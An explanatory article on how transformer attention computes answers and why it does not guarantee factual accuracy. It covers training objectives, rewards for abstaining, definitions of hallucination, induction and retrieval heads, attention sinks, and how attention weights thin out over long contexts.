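# Transformer attention and factual accuracy: what the architecture guarantees and what it does not

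## What does a transformer compute when it answers a factual question?

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of text and predicts how it continues. Researchers at Google introduced the design in 2017 for machine translation, and most large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now use some version of it. Its characteristic part is attention, which scores earlier pieces of the text for relevance and combines information from them in proportion to the scores. Because the scores measure relevance within the text rather than whether a statement is true of the world, it is not obvious how much attention contributes to a correct answer. A short prompt, "The capital of France is", is enough to show how the calculation works.

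### From prompt to next token

A program called a tokenizer first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. This prompt has five. The model then looks up each token's row in the embedding matrix, a table of learned numbers with one row for every token in the vocabulary. The prompt is now five vectors, each hundreds of numbers long in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. The model also adds information about word order.

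The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Most research on the inside of these models uses a picture from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*: a layer adds something to the vector it receives and leaves the rest in place. The running total at each position is the residual stream. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update compactly:

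$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{MHA}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{FFN}}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$, the first $\Delta$ is what that layer's attention heads add, and the second is what its feed-forward part, the MLP layer, adds.

Attention heads are the only components that move information between positions. At "is", a head can give a large weight to "France" and add some of the information in the stream at "France" to the stream at "is". Each position can access only itself and earlier positions, so only the final position can combine information from the whole prompt.

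The MLP layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a common interpretation of the layer as a memory, in which the first matrix holds patterns to detect and the second holds the content to add when a pattern is present. Beckmann (2026) gives an idealised example in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*. Attention brings "Michael" to the position of "Jordan", an MLP layer combines the two into a representation of the basketball player, and the weights attached to that representation add "plays basketball". Beckmann prefers to call this "feature recall" rather than "factual recall", partly because the connections a model forms in training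 can be wrong, though the layer performs the same multiplication whether they are right or wrong.

After the last layer, the model rescales the stream at "is" and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which yields one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p(\text{token } k) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

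A token whose logit is 4 higher than another's therefore gets about 55 times the probability. Because each layer only adds to the stream, the logit for " Paris" is a sum (ignoring the rescaling), with one term for the original embedding and one for each attention head and MLP layer. Every term is computed only from the prompt and the trained weights.

The logit lens shows the sum building up by applying the unembedding matrix to the stream at an intermediate layer. *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) applies it to GPT2-Medium, a small older model, on a question about the capital of Poland. The top token was "Poland" at layer 18 and "Warsaw" after the MLP in layer 19. *MicroLens* (2026) finds a similar order in a newer model, Gemma-3-4B, on a harder task. With prompts such as "the capital of the state containing Dallas is",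 the state became readable at the final token before the capital did in 92% of the US items. The logit lens is a fairly blunt tool that shows what the stream resembles in vocabulary terms, but these results fit the picture of an answer that accumulates over layers.

The output is still a probability distribution, and software has to pick a token from it. *Generating text*, a chapter of an online book by Eric Silberstein, shows the result of running the France prompt through a 20-layer model with a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens. " Paris" got about 98%, and " the" and " also" were among the runners-up. If the software always takes the top token, the same prompt always produces the same text. If it samples according to the probabilities, it picks " Paris" about 98 times in 100, and a setting called temperature makes unlikely tokens rarer or more common. The software then adds the chosen token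 to the prompt, and the model computes the next distribution.

The 98% is the probability that the next token is " Paris", not the model's confidence that Paris is the capital of France. Some of the remaining 2% belongs to continuations such as "the" or "also", which can begin true sentences. A model that has learned a fact thoroughly could still spread its probability thinly over many phrasings of it.

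### What training rewards

Pretraining adjusts the model's weights to make each actual next token in an enormous body of text more probable. The penalty at each position is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the text has "Paris" and the model gave it 0.98, the penalty is about 0.02. If a web page has "Lyon" and the model gave it 0.0001, the penalty is about 9.2, and the adjustment makes "Lyon" more probable in that context even though the page is wrong. Truth matters to this objective only as far as it helps prediction. It helps a great deal for European capitals, because nearly everyone who writes about them writes the same thing.

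Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small transformers on contradictory text in which each mathematics problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with an error. Probability was measured across the correct solution and every error the generator could have produced, so a model that only reproduced the frequencies would put 50% on the correct solution. An 86-million-parameter model put 59% on it when the errors were random, but 48.8% when they all followed one consistent false rule. The small shortfall from 50% came from the false solutions being slightly shorter. The difference between random and consistent errors persisted in models of up to 3.08 billion parameters. When there were four consistently wrong solutions for every correct one, the model preferred the wrong solution in 90% of pairs.

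So prediction favoured the truth a little, but only over errors with no pattern to learn. There was one exception, which Krestnikov cannot explain: a differently built false rule lost out to the correct answers. The corpora are also mostly synthetic mathematics, and Krestnikov makes no claims about production models. Still, a popular misconception resembles the consistent false rule more than it resembles random noise, and nothing in the objective specifically removes it.

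In a second experiment, *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested publicly released checkpoints saved during the pretraining of OLMo3, a full-sized open model. In one test, the prompt gave obvious truths and falsehoods with correct labels, and the model then had to label claims whose plausibility is misleading, such as "A day on Mercury lasts longer than a year on Mercury", which is true. Successive checkpoints switched back and forth between tracking what is true and tracking what sounds true, rather than improving steadily, while performance on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable. The prompts were deliberately tricky and the models had only been pretrained, so the results do not measure how often a finished chatbot is wrong. They are evidence against the idea that more next-token training reliably teaches a model to distinguish what is true from what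 sounds plausible.

Developers do not stop at pretraining. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model produces answers, a grader checks them against a known solution, and the training strengthens whatever scored well. Accuracy now counts directly, at least on questions for which somebody has the answer. The details of the scoring matter, though. With 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, a guess can never do worse than "I don't know", as *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) points out. The paper's remedy is to subtract $\lambda$ points for a wrong answer and give 0 for abstention. A model that is right with probability $p$ then expects $p - \lambda(1-p)$ from answering, so answering pays only when

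$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 1$ the threshold is 50%, and with $\lambda = 4$ it is 80%. Describing the penalty in the prompt did not work well. The frontier models of 2025 still gave many wrong answers under threat of severe penalties, so the paper argues for changing the training.

Two other experiments varied the reward for abstaining. *TruthRL* (2025) compared rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5. The negative reward increased hallucination, the positive one made the model abstain too much, and zero gave the best balance. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstention could cut incorrect answers substantially without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. The best reward presumably depends on how the scheme scores right and wrong answers, since the score for abstaining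 matters only relative to those two. In every version, the grader's answer key is available only during training, so when a user later asks a question, the model still has only its prompt and its adjusted weights.

### Accuracy, faithfulness and confidence

A transformer can be "reliable" in several senses, and a technique that improves one may have no effect on the others or even make them worse. A statement is factually accurate if it agrees with the world. It is faithful to context if it agrees with the text the user supplied, whether or not that text is true. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) defines these two terms in much this way. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be right.

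Each can fail while the other two hold. Suppose that a model reads a supplied page and reports its confidence with every answer.

- Accuracy fails alone when the page misprints the date of a treaty and the model repeats the misprint with 80% confidence, provided that eight in ten of its answers at that level are right. This one is among the other two.
- Faithfulness fails alone when the page places the 2024 Olympics on Mars, the user asks where they took place according to the page, and the model answers "Paris" with well-founded confidence that Paris was the real host.
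- Calibration fails alone when the model correctly copies a hundred true answers from the page and reports 50% confidence in each.

The Mars example comes from *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), where it is part of an argument for narrowing the meaning of "hallucination". Researchers use the word for fluent statements that are false or unsupported, often without saying which. Bang and colleagues want to keep it for statements that conflict with a source the model had. They call a hallucination intrinsic if it conflicts with the supplied text and extrinsic if it conflicts with the training data, as when a model describes a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist. By this definition, a model whose training data ended in September 2023 is out of date rather than hallucinating when it names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics.

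Distinguishing hallucination from factual error is useful in practice because the two are checked against different sources and need different remedies. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) makes the same distinction, with factuality checked against an authority outside the system and hallucination checked only against the evidence the model was supposed to use. Abstaining when unsure prevents fabrication but adds no knowledge, while supplying a current document can correct an outdated answer. However, Bang and colleagues do not count a statement as a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it, so a model can repeat myths that are common on the web and make many errors while still having a low hallucination rate.

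The definitions also depend on where an answer comes from. Parametric knowledge is information in the trained weights, and contextual knowledge is information in the text the model is reading. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) creates a conflict between the two with a prompt that states that the capital of France is Beijing and then asks what the capital is. The answer "Beijing" would be faithful to the prompt but inaccurate, and "Paris" would be the reverse. Both candidates reach the output as additions to the residual stream, and the final softmax receives only their combined effect on the scores.

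### How researchers look inside

Researchers mostly use four techniques to find out which components supplied an answer. The simplest is ablation, in which they replace a component's output with zeros, its average over many prompts, or its output on an unrelated prompt, and see whether the answer changes. A large change shows that the answer depended on the component. Ferrando and colleagues note that later components sometimes compensate for the damage, so a small change is weaker evidence that the answer didn't depend on it. A crude replacement can also push the model into a state that never occurs in normal use.

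Activation patching is more targeted. A researcher runs "The capital of Italy is", saves one internal vector, and inserts it at the same place while the model processes the prompt about France. If the output switches to "Rome", that vector carried information that distinguishes the two prompts. The test shows that the vector can cause the answer, but the fact may be stored elsewhere and only pass through that point.

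A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on the model's internal vectors, for instance to separate true statements from false ones. High accuracy on new examples shows that the probe can extract this information from the vectors, but not that the model uses it. A sufficiently powerful probe may also have learned the task by itself. To show that the model uses the information, a researcher has to alter the relevant direction in the vectors and check whether the output changes as expected.

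Features are directions in the model's vectors that tend to stand for one concept, such as a person or a city. Models seem to represent more features than their vectors have dimensions, so individual numbers in a vector rarely mean anything on their own. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild each vector from a few entries in a long list of candidate features, which people can label by looking at the texts that activate them. This can reveal concepts that nobody thought to probe for. But the labels are human interpretations, and the rebuilt vector is only approximate. One study that Ferrando and colleagues cite found 1–15% of the variation missing, and the missing part affects the model's predictions more than random noise would.

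## How does attention weigh the tokens in the context?

Attention was introduced in 2014, three years before the transformer. Neural translation systems at the time processed a sentence one word at a time and compressed it into a single fixed-length vector, from which a second network generated the translation. Quality fell sharply on long sentences. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, kept one vector per source word instead. Before generating each word of the translation, their network scored how well every source position matched the next word, turned the scores into weights with a softmax, and took the weighted average of the vectors. For systems trained on sentences of up to 50 words, this raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 17.8 to 26.8.

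The weights also looked sensible. When the system translated "European Economic Area" into French, it matched "zone" with "Area", skipping two words. It used both "the" and "man" to choose the article in "l'homme", whose form depends on the noun after it. In this setting, a relevant word is one that helps to choose the next output word.

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, then dropped the recurrent network, the part that read word by word, and built the transformer around attention. They also replaced the learned scoring network with a plain multiplication of vectors, which computers can do much faster. Their formula is still the standard one:

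$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

### The formula, symbol by symbol

Each attention head has three matrices of trained weights, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$. At every position, the head multiplies the residual stream by each matrix to get three shorter vectors, the query $q$, the key $k$ and the value $v$. People interpret the query as a description of the information relevant to that position, the key as a description of the token that queries are matched against, and the value as the information the token passes on if it matches. $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are tables of these vectors, with one row per token. The symbol $\top$ swaps the rows and columns of $K$, so $QK^\top$ holds the dot product of every query with every key. The number of entries in a query or key vector is $d$, which was 64 in the original model.

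For a single position $i$, the calculation has three steps:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j$$

The score $s_{ij}$ is high when the query at $i$ and the key at $j$ point in similar directions. The softmax turns the scores into attention weights $a_{ij}$, and the output $o_i$ is the sum of the values weighted by $a_{ij}$.

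The division by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the scores from growing with the number of entries in the vectors. If the entries of $q$ and $k$ were independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product would have variance $d$, so for $d = 64$ a typical score would be about 8 or −8. When scores differ by that much, nearly all the weight goes to one token. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that small changes to the scores would then hardly affect the output, so the gradients used in training would be very small.

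The sums stop at $i$ because the causal mask sets the score of every later token to $-\infty$ before the softmax. Since $e^{-\infty} = 0$, those tokens get a weight of exactly zero. Without the mask, a model in training could read the token it is supposed to predict.

One head produces one weighted average per position, which is a poor way to collect several kinds of information at once. The original transformer therefore ran eight heads in parallel in each layer, each with its own matrices. Vaswani and colleagues described joining the eight outputs end to end and multiplying the result by one more matrix, $W_O$. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that this is equivalent to multiplying each head's output by its own slice of $W_O$ and adding each product to the residual stream. Researchers can therefore study the contribution of a single head, or remove it.

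### What the formula guarantees

In standard attention, every visible token gets a weight above zero, the weights sum to one, and the output is a weighted average of the value vectors. This means a head's output cannot fall outside the range of the values it receives. The weights depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score leaves them unchanged. A weight of 0.8 therefore shows that a token matched the query much better than the other visible tokens did, but it may still have matched badly.

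Attention multiplies the residual stream by trained weights to produce queries, keys and values. The score measures only how well a query and a key match, and the formula has no term for whether the text is true.

Suppose that a head at the end of a question about the capital of France can attend to three tokens, with scaled scores of 4, 2 and 1. The exponentials are 54.6, 7.39 and 2.72, which add up to about 64.7, so the weights are about 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The top token's key stands for "stated capital of France" and its value stands for "Paris", so the output is mostly "Paris".

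Changing only that value to "Lyon" moves the output to "Lyon" but leaves the weights at 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, because values play no part in the scores. Elhage and colleagues describe the two halves of the calculation as "completely separable": the query and key matrices determine where a head takes information from, and the value and output matrices determine what information it moves.

In a real model, though, a token's key and value are both computed from the same vector, $k_j = W_K x_j$ and $v_j = W_V x_j$, so replacing "Paris" with "Lyon" in the text can change the key as well as the value. By the time a head in layer 20 computes its keys, 19 layers have added to $x_j$. If one of them had added a signal meaning roughly "this statement is implausible", the later head's key matrix could turn that signal into a lower score, and the statement would get less weight. Alternatively, the value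 could carry the signal to the final position, where later layers could use it to lower the logit for "Lyon".

A transformer can discount a false statement in its context, but the attention formula does not ensure that it will. The model would have to learn to mark the statement as false, using associations in its weights or other text in the prompt, and then learn to use that mark to discount the statement.

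### What counts as relevant in a trained model

Training adjusts the query and key matrices to improve the model's predictions. A token is therefore "relevant" to a position, loosely, if moving information from the token to that position tended to help predict text during training. Researchers have worked out what makes a token relevant for some attention heads.

#### Induction heads

An induction head continues a pattern that has already appeared. Given a text of the form A B … A, it raises the probability that B comes next. For example, after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head makes "sat on the mat" more likely (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*).

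The mechanism takes two heads in different layers. The earlier head copies information about each token into the next position, so the vector at B also contains the information that A came before it. When the model reaches the second A, the induction head's query matches that information, and the head gives B a large weight and raises its logit. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that one layer is not enough because B and the second A initially have no information in common. Induction heads show that an earlier layer can change what a later head can match on. A mark of implausibility would have to affect attention in the same way, with an earlier layer adding the mark and a later head matching on it.

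Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by testing them on a random sequence of tokens that repeats. To qualify, a head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence, and its output must raise that token's logit. The heads do this even though a random sequence states no facts. If a document contains "The capital of France is Lyon" and the phrase "The capital of France is" appears again later, the heads favour "Lyon", just as they would favour "Paris" if the document had said that. Olsson and colleagues also saw these heads handle more abstract patterns, in which the current token only resembles the earlier one, so they probably do more than literal copying.

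#### Retrieval heads

Retrieval heads copy an answer out of a long text. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for them with the needle-in-a-haystack test, which hides a short statement in a long, unrelated document and then asks about it. They counted a head as copying a token when the token was in the hidden statement, the head gave it the largest weight, and the model was writing that same token. A head's retrieval score is the fraction of the statement's tokens that it copies, so a head that copies nine out of ten scores 0.9.

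Across about 600 trials per model, only 3–6% of heads scored above 0.1, and 45–73% scored exactly zero. When Wu and colleagues masked the 50 strongest retrieval heads, about 5% of the total, every model's score on the test fell below 50. Masking random heads did much less damage. In one trial, the hidden statement was that eating a sandwich in Dolores Park is the best way to spend a sunny day in San Francisco. With its retrieval heads masked, the model recommended the Golden Gate Bridge instead.

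This tests faithfulness to context, although the paper calls the failure one of factuality. The best thing to do in San Francisco is a matter of opinion, and visiting the bridge is a reasonable suggestion. The answer is wrong only because the document gives a different one. If the document had contained a falsehood, a working retrieval head would have copied that too. Retrieval heads also seem to matter little for remembered facts. When Mistral-7B-Instruct answered standard test questions directly, without writing out its reasoning, masking these heads made almost no difference. On questions about recent news articles that the model had to look up in the supplied text, masking them cut the score by up to 23.1%.

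Even with all heads intact, the models sometimes copied from the wrong sentence. In these cases, the retrieval heads were active but put their attention weight on an irrelevant part of the document. Finding the right passage also gets harder in longer texts. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) notes that the score counts only exact copying, so it can miss heads that pick up the meaning of a passage for the model to paraphrase.

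#### Attention sinks

A transformer often gives its largest attention weights to a token that contributes almost nothing. In a model with 15 billion parameters, Qiu and colleagues found that the first token received 46.7% of attention on average across the layers, and 83% in one layer (cited in Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026, *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*). The first token is usually a marker for the beginning of the sequence and has no meaning of its own.

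*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) gave the pattern its name and traced it to the rule that weights sum to one. A head that has found nothing useful still has to put its weight somewhere, and the first token is visible from every position. The weight does little there because the first token's value vector is close to zero, as *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) sets out. If the sink takes a share $a_0$, the output is approximately

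$$o_i \approx (1 - a_{i0}) \times (\text{weighted average of the other values})$$

The sink therefore scales down the head's output. If we add a first token with a score of 7 and a value of zero to the toy case, it takes 0.944 of the weight, and the weight on the "Paris" token drops from 0.844 to 0.047. The three original tokens keep the same relative weights, but the head now adds very little to the residual stream.

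For some tasks, a sink is unavoidable. Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, considers a model that has to output the average of the earlier tokens at a trigger token and zero everywhere else. If a one-layer softmax model puts a fixed share of its weight on ordinary tokens where the output should be zero, its value matrix has to shrink those tokens to almost nothing. But the same matrix has to preserve them so that the model can output their average at the trigger. The model therefore has to put nearly all its weight on the first token until the trigger comes. For deeper models, Ran-Milo proves only that at least one layer must have a sink at some position.

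Ran-Milo points to two real heads that behave like this. One in Gemma 7B acts on apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token, and one in Llama 2-7B is active on computer code and dormant on Wikipedia text. Wu and colleagues found that when a model made up an answer instead of finding the hidden statement, its retrieval heads were also attending mostly to the first token. The rest of the model still produced a fluent sentence.

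It is less clear whether a sink is always empty. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) describes evidence that many heads that specialise in sinks are redundant, yet removing the first token can badly damage a model that has learned to rely on it. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites a recent argument that, in models that process images as well as text, the sink holds global information that influences the output.

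Designers can also drop the rule that a head's weights must sum to 1. One variant adds 1 to the softmax denominator, so that all the weights can approach zero together. In the small models of *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, this helped only partly, and other early tokens still served as sinks. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) scored each token independently, without normalisation. In models with a billion parameters, its measure of sinks fell from 45% to about 2.5%. Qiu and colleagues kept the softmax and added a gate that can scale down a head's output, which cut the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%.

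Rizwan and colleagues could not reproduce the gate's effect in models of about a million parameters, but those models may be too small to show it. They also found that changing only the training objective removed almost the whole sink, and concluded that the objective, not the architecture, produces the sink. This is compatible with Ran-Milo's proof, which shows that softmax needs a sink for a certain kind of task but does not establish how often such tasks arise in training.

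Some of these changes have reached large models. In Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, 69 of the 93 layers replace softmax attention with a running summary of fixed size, and the other 24 have gates. Attention weights are therefore no longer guaranteed to be positive and sum to one in every layer of every current model. The replacements still compute everything from the residual stream and trained weights, so they do not compare anything with the world either.

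### Do attention weights explain the answer?

Attention weights are easy to display, so researchers often coloured the words of a text by weight and took the most heavily weighted words to be the reason for the output. Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this interpretation in *Attention is not Explanation*. Most of their experiments used recurrent networks with one attention layer on top, on tasks such as deciding whether a film review is positive.

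"Attention is not Explanation" compared the weights with two other measures of a word's importance, which were how sensitive the prediction is to small changes in the word and how much the prediction changes when the word is removed. On a scale where 0 means no correspondence and 1 means the same ranking, agreement with the sensitivity measure was between 0.35 and 0.47 for most of the classification tasks, but only about 0.1 for telling hockey posts from baseball posts. The paper then kept the trained network fixed and searched for very different weights that gave the same prediction. In one negative review, the network had put its weight on "waste". Moving the weight to "was" left the output at 0.01, and shuffling the weights at random typically changed it by only 0.006. The paper argued that it is misleading to present "waste" as the reason for the prediction when weight on "was" gives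 the same output.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the first comparison convincing but objected to the second. Jain and Wallace had run a separate automated search for new weights on each review, bypassing the part of the network that normally computes them, so they hadn't shown that any trained model would work that way. There are also many ways to combine a review's words, 179 on average, into a single yes-or-no score, so the weights can vary a great deal. And a second explanation does not make the first one false, since attention provides, in Wiegreffe and Pinter's words, "an explanation; not the explanation".

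Wiegreffe and Pinter backed this up with experiments. On two news datasets, a model with equal weights on every word did almost as well as one with learned attention (0.960 against 0.964 on one of them), so they could not use those datasets to settle the question. On the others, they trained whole models to imitate the original predictions while using different weights. This worked, but the weights could not be made to differ as much from the originals as those Jain and Wallace had found by searching separately for each review. Wiegreffe and Pinter then gave each set of weights to a simpler network that processes each word separately. On film reviews, the original weights gave a score of 0.905, equal weights 0.863 and the imitator's weights 0.700. In three of the four datasets, including the film reviews, the learned weights had captured something useful about the words that the imitator's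 had not. On the fourth, a set of medical records on anaemia, the two did equally well.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that researchers should be wary of treating attention as the one faithful account of a prediction, and Jain and Wallace accept that a prediction may have several plausible explanations. Much of the remaining disagreement is about what an explanation has to do. Attention can qualify if an explanation only has to be plausible to a reader, but the weights alone are weak evidence of what caused the output. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, altered the attention weights of trained classifiers and reached a similar middle position, that attention "noisily predicts" which inputs matter overall but is not a fail-safe indicator.

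Attention weights are harder to interpret in a large language model. Jain and Wallace suspected that the difficulty arose partly because each vector in a recurrent network already contains information from the surrounding words, so a weight on the position of "waste" is not simply a weight on the word "waste". The same is true of a transformer after its first layer, and a transformer has many layers with many heads in each. Attention sinks add another problem, because the largest weight may fall on a token whose value vector is almost zero. One partial fix, which *Order in the Court* (2021) lists among the responses to the dispute, is to consider the size of the transformed value vectors as well as the weights.

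Later work relies more on interventions such as ablation, which Wu and colleagues used when they masked retrieval heads. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) compares removing induction heads with blocking only their characteristic attention pattern, in which the current token attends to the one that followed its earlier occurrence. In Llama-3-8B, blocking this pattern in 1% of induction heads hurt performance about as much as removing those heads. This links the drop in performance to a specific attention pattern, which visualising attention weights alone cannot do.

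Interventions can mislead too. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) studied how 12 models learn a task from ten examples in the prompt, comparing induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task itself, such as "give the opposite of this word". Removing induction heads seemed to hurt performance, but heads that score highly on one measure tend to score fairly highly on the other. When Yin and Steinhardt spared the top function-vector heads, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters hurt performance no more than removing random ones. Removing function-vector heads still hurt it a lot. They suggest that earlier studies had credited induction with the effects of heads that do both. The blocking experiment doesn't fully answer this, since a head could need the induction pattern to gather its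 information and still output something other than a copy.

A single head may also not be the right thing to study. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* describes transformers trained on artificial sequences that required several independent calculations. The models kept the results in separate directions of the residual stream but did not need separate heads for each calculation. Only the heads' combined contribution had to be right, so a head that makes no sense on its own may contribute to several calculations.

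If blocking attention to one sentence in the prompt changes a model's answer to a factual question from "Lyon" to "Paris", then the first answer depended on that sentence. The same change could occur whether the sentence or the model's memory is wrong, so a researcher needs another source to determine which answer is correct.

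## Does attention still find the right passage when the context is long?

Several current models accept a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words. A user can paste in a large collection of reports and ask a question that a single sentence answers. The model can use that sentence only if its attention heads give the sentence's tokens enough weight to affect the output. Softmax makes this harder as the text grows, because every token gets some weight and the weights sum to one. Researchers call this loss of focus "attention dispersion."

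### Why the weights thin out

Suppose that one relevant token scores $\Delta$ above $N-1$ distractors, which all have the same score. Its attention weight is

$$a = \frac{e^{\Delta}}{e^{\Delta} + (N-1)} = \frac{1}{1+(N-1)e^{-\Delta}}$$

With $\Delta = 5$, each distractor gets less than 1% of the weight that the relevant token gets. The relevant token's own weight is about 0.60 when $N = 101$, 0.13 when $N = 1{,}001$ and 0.015 when $N = 10{,}001$. Its score is still the highest by the same margin at $N = 10{,}001$, but there are so many distractors that together they get almost all the weight.

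To keep half the weight, the token needs a lead of $\ln(N-1)$, which is 4.6 for 101 tokens, 9.2 for 10,001 and 13.8 for about a million. The required lead grows slowly, but Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025) proved in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that the actual lead in a standard transformer cannot grow without limit.

The first half of the proof assumes that every score lies between two constants, $m$ and $M$, however long the text is. Let $\theta$ be the temperature, a fixed positive number that divides the scores before the softmax. The largest possible numerator is then $e^{M/\theta}$. The denominator has $n$ terms, one per token, and each is at least $e^{m/\theta}$. So no weight can exceed

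$$\frac{e^{M/\theta}}{n\,e^{m/\theta}} = \frac{1}{n}\,e^{(M-m)/\theta}$$

which shrinks to zero as $n$ grows.

The second half shows that a transformer's scores have such limits. The vocabulary is finite, so the input vectors fit inside a closed and bounded region. MLP layers are continuous functions, so they map any such region to another one. Attention layers output weighted averages of the values, which stay within the region the values span. The queries, the keys and their dot products therefore stay within fixed bounds at every layer.

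The theorem assumes bounded scores, a fixed temperature above zero and attention over all tokens, and most proposed remedies break one of these assumptions. It implies that every head has some context length beyond which no token gets more than, say, 1% of the weight, but that length can be enormous.

How soon it arrives depends on the spread between the highest and lowest scores. Veličković and colleagues measured this spread in Gemma 2B, a small Google model, on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. It averaged 5.7 across the heads, with a maximum of 14.8. For a given spread, the toy case above gives the top token the most weight possible, because every distractor has the lowest score. A head with a spread of 5.7 could therefore give no token more than about 7% of its weight at 4,000 tokens. A head with a spread of 14.8 could put over 99% on one token at that length, and still about 70% at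 a million tokens if the spread stayed the same. In the larger Gemma 7B, the widest spread was 32.7, and for such a head the bound is too loose to matter at any length in use today. So the theorem does not determine whether a particular model will miss a passage at a million tokens, and that has to be tested.

Veličković and colleagues trained a model with a single attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. It was right 98.6% of the time with 16 items, 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384, and its attention weights spread out as the sets grew. Setting the temperature to zero puts all the weight on the top-scoring item, which makes things worse when the wrong item has the top score, as sometimes happens with large sets. Lowering the temperature only when the weights were spread out helped a little, raising accuracy from 53.8% to 57.7% with 1,024 items. A long input can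 therefore give the right item too little weight even when it has the top score, or keep it from having the top score.

### Ten thousand documents in one prompt

Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, looked for these problems in a more realistic task. They filled a model's context with up to 10,000 short documents, each labelled with a random four-digit code, followed by a search query. The model had to output the code of the document that answered the query. They trained BlockSearch, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, to do this with 256 documents at a time, then tested it on much larger collections. For each of 400 web-search queries, the full collection held the right document and 24 others chosen because they looked relevant.

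With 500 documents, the model's first choice was right for 95.8% of queries (Recall@1). This fell to 43.8% with 2,500 documents, 18.8% with 5,000 and 0.2% with 10,000, or about 950,000 tokens.

To find out why, Gollapudi and colleagues examined layer 19, where the model determines the first digit of its answer. They split the layer's attention output into the part that came from the right document and the part that came from everything else. The right document's share fell from 0.91 with 500 documents to 0.19 with 2,500 and 0.01 with 10,000. The total size of the output fell by only about 36%, because the thousands of tiny contributions from irrelevant documents did not cancel out. As a result, most of what the layer added to the residual stream in the longer contexts came from the wrong documents.

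Gollapudi and colleagues name dispersion as the main cause of the collapse, but their measurements suggest that the number of documents explains less than half of it. In the six heads of layer 19 that do most of the retrieving, the right document's share of the attention weight fell from 0.82 to 0.0018, which means its odds fell by a factor of about 2,800. Having 20 times as many documents accounts for a factor of 20, and the remaining factor of 140 comes from the right document's score falling relative to the rest.

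The document's best raw score dropped from 25.3 to 13.9, even though the document had not changed. In BlockSearch, a document's tokens attend only to that document, so its keys are almost the same however many other documents there are. The drop must therefore come mainly from the query vector, which earlier layers build partly by attending to the whole collection. Dispersion in those layers may have degraded the query vector. But the model was also working with about 40 times as many documents as in training, and it could have failed in other ways.

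Some heads still located the right document when the model as a whole did not. With 5,000 documents, at least one of the 16 heads in layer 19 ranked the right document first for 33% of queries, while the model named it for 18.8%. With 10,000 documents, the figures were 8% and 0.2%. "At least one head" is a generous standard, since the model has no way to identify the right head in advance. When the researchers added up the scores from all 16 heads, the right document came first for only 6% of queries at 5,000 documents and practically none at 10,000. Still, the gap between the individual heads and the model's output shows that the model sometimes loses information that one of its heads has found.

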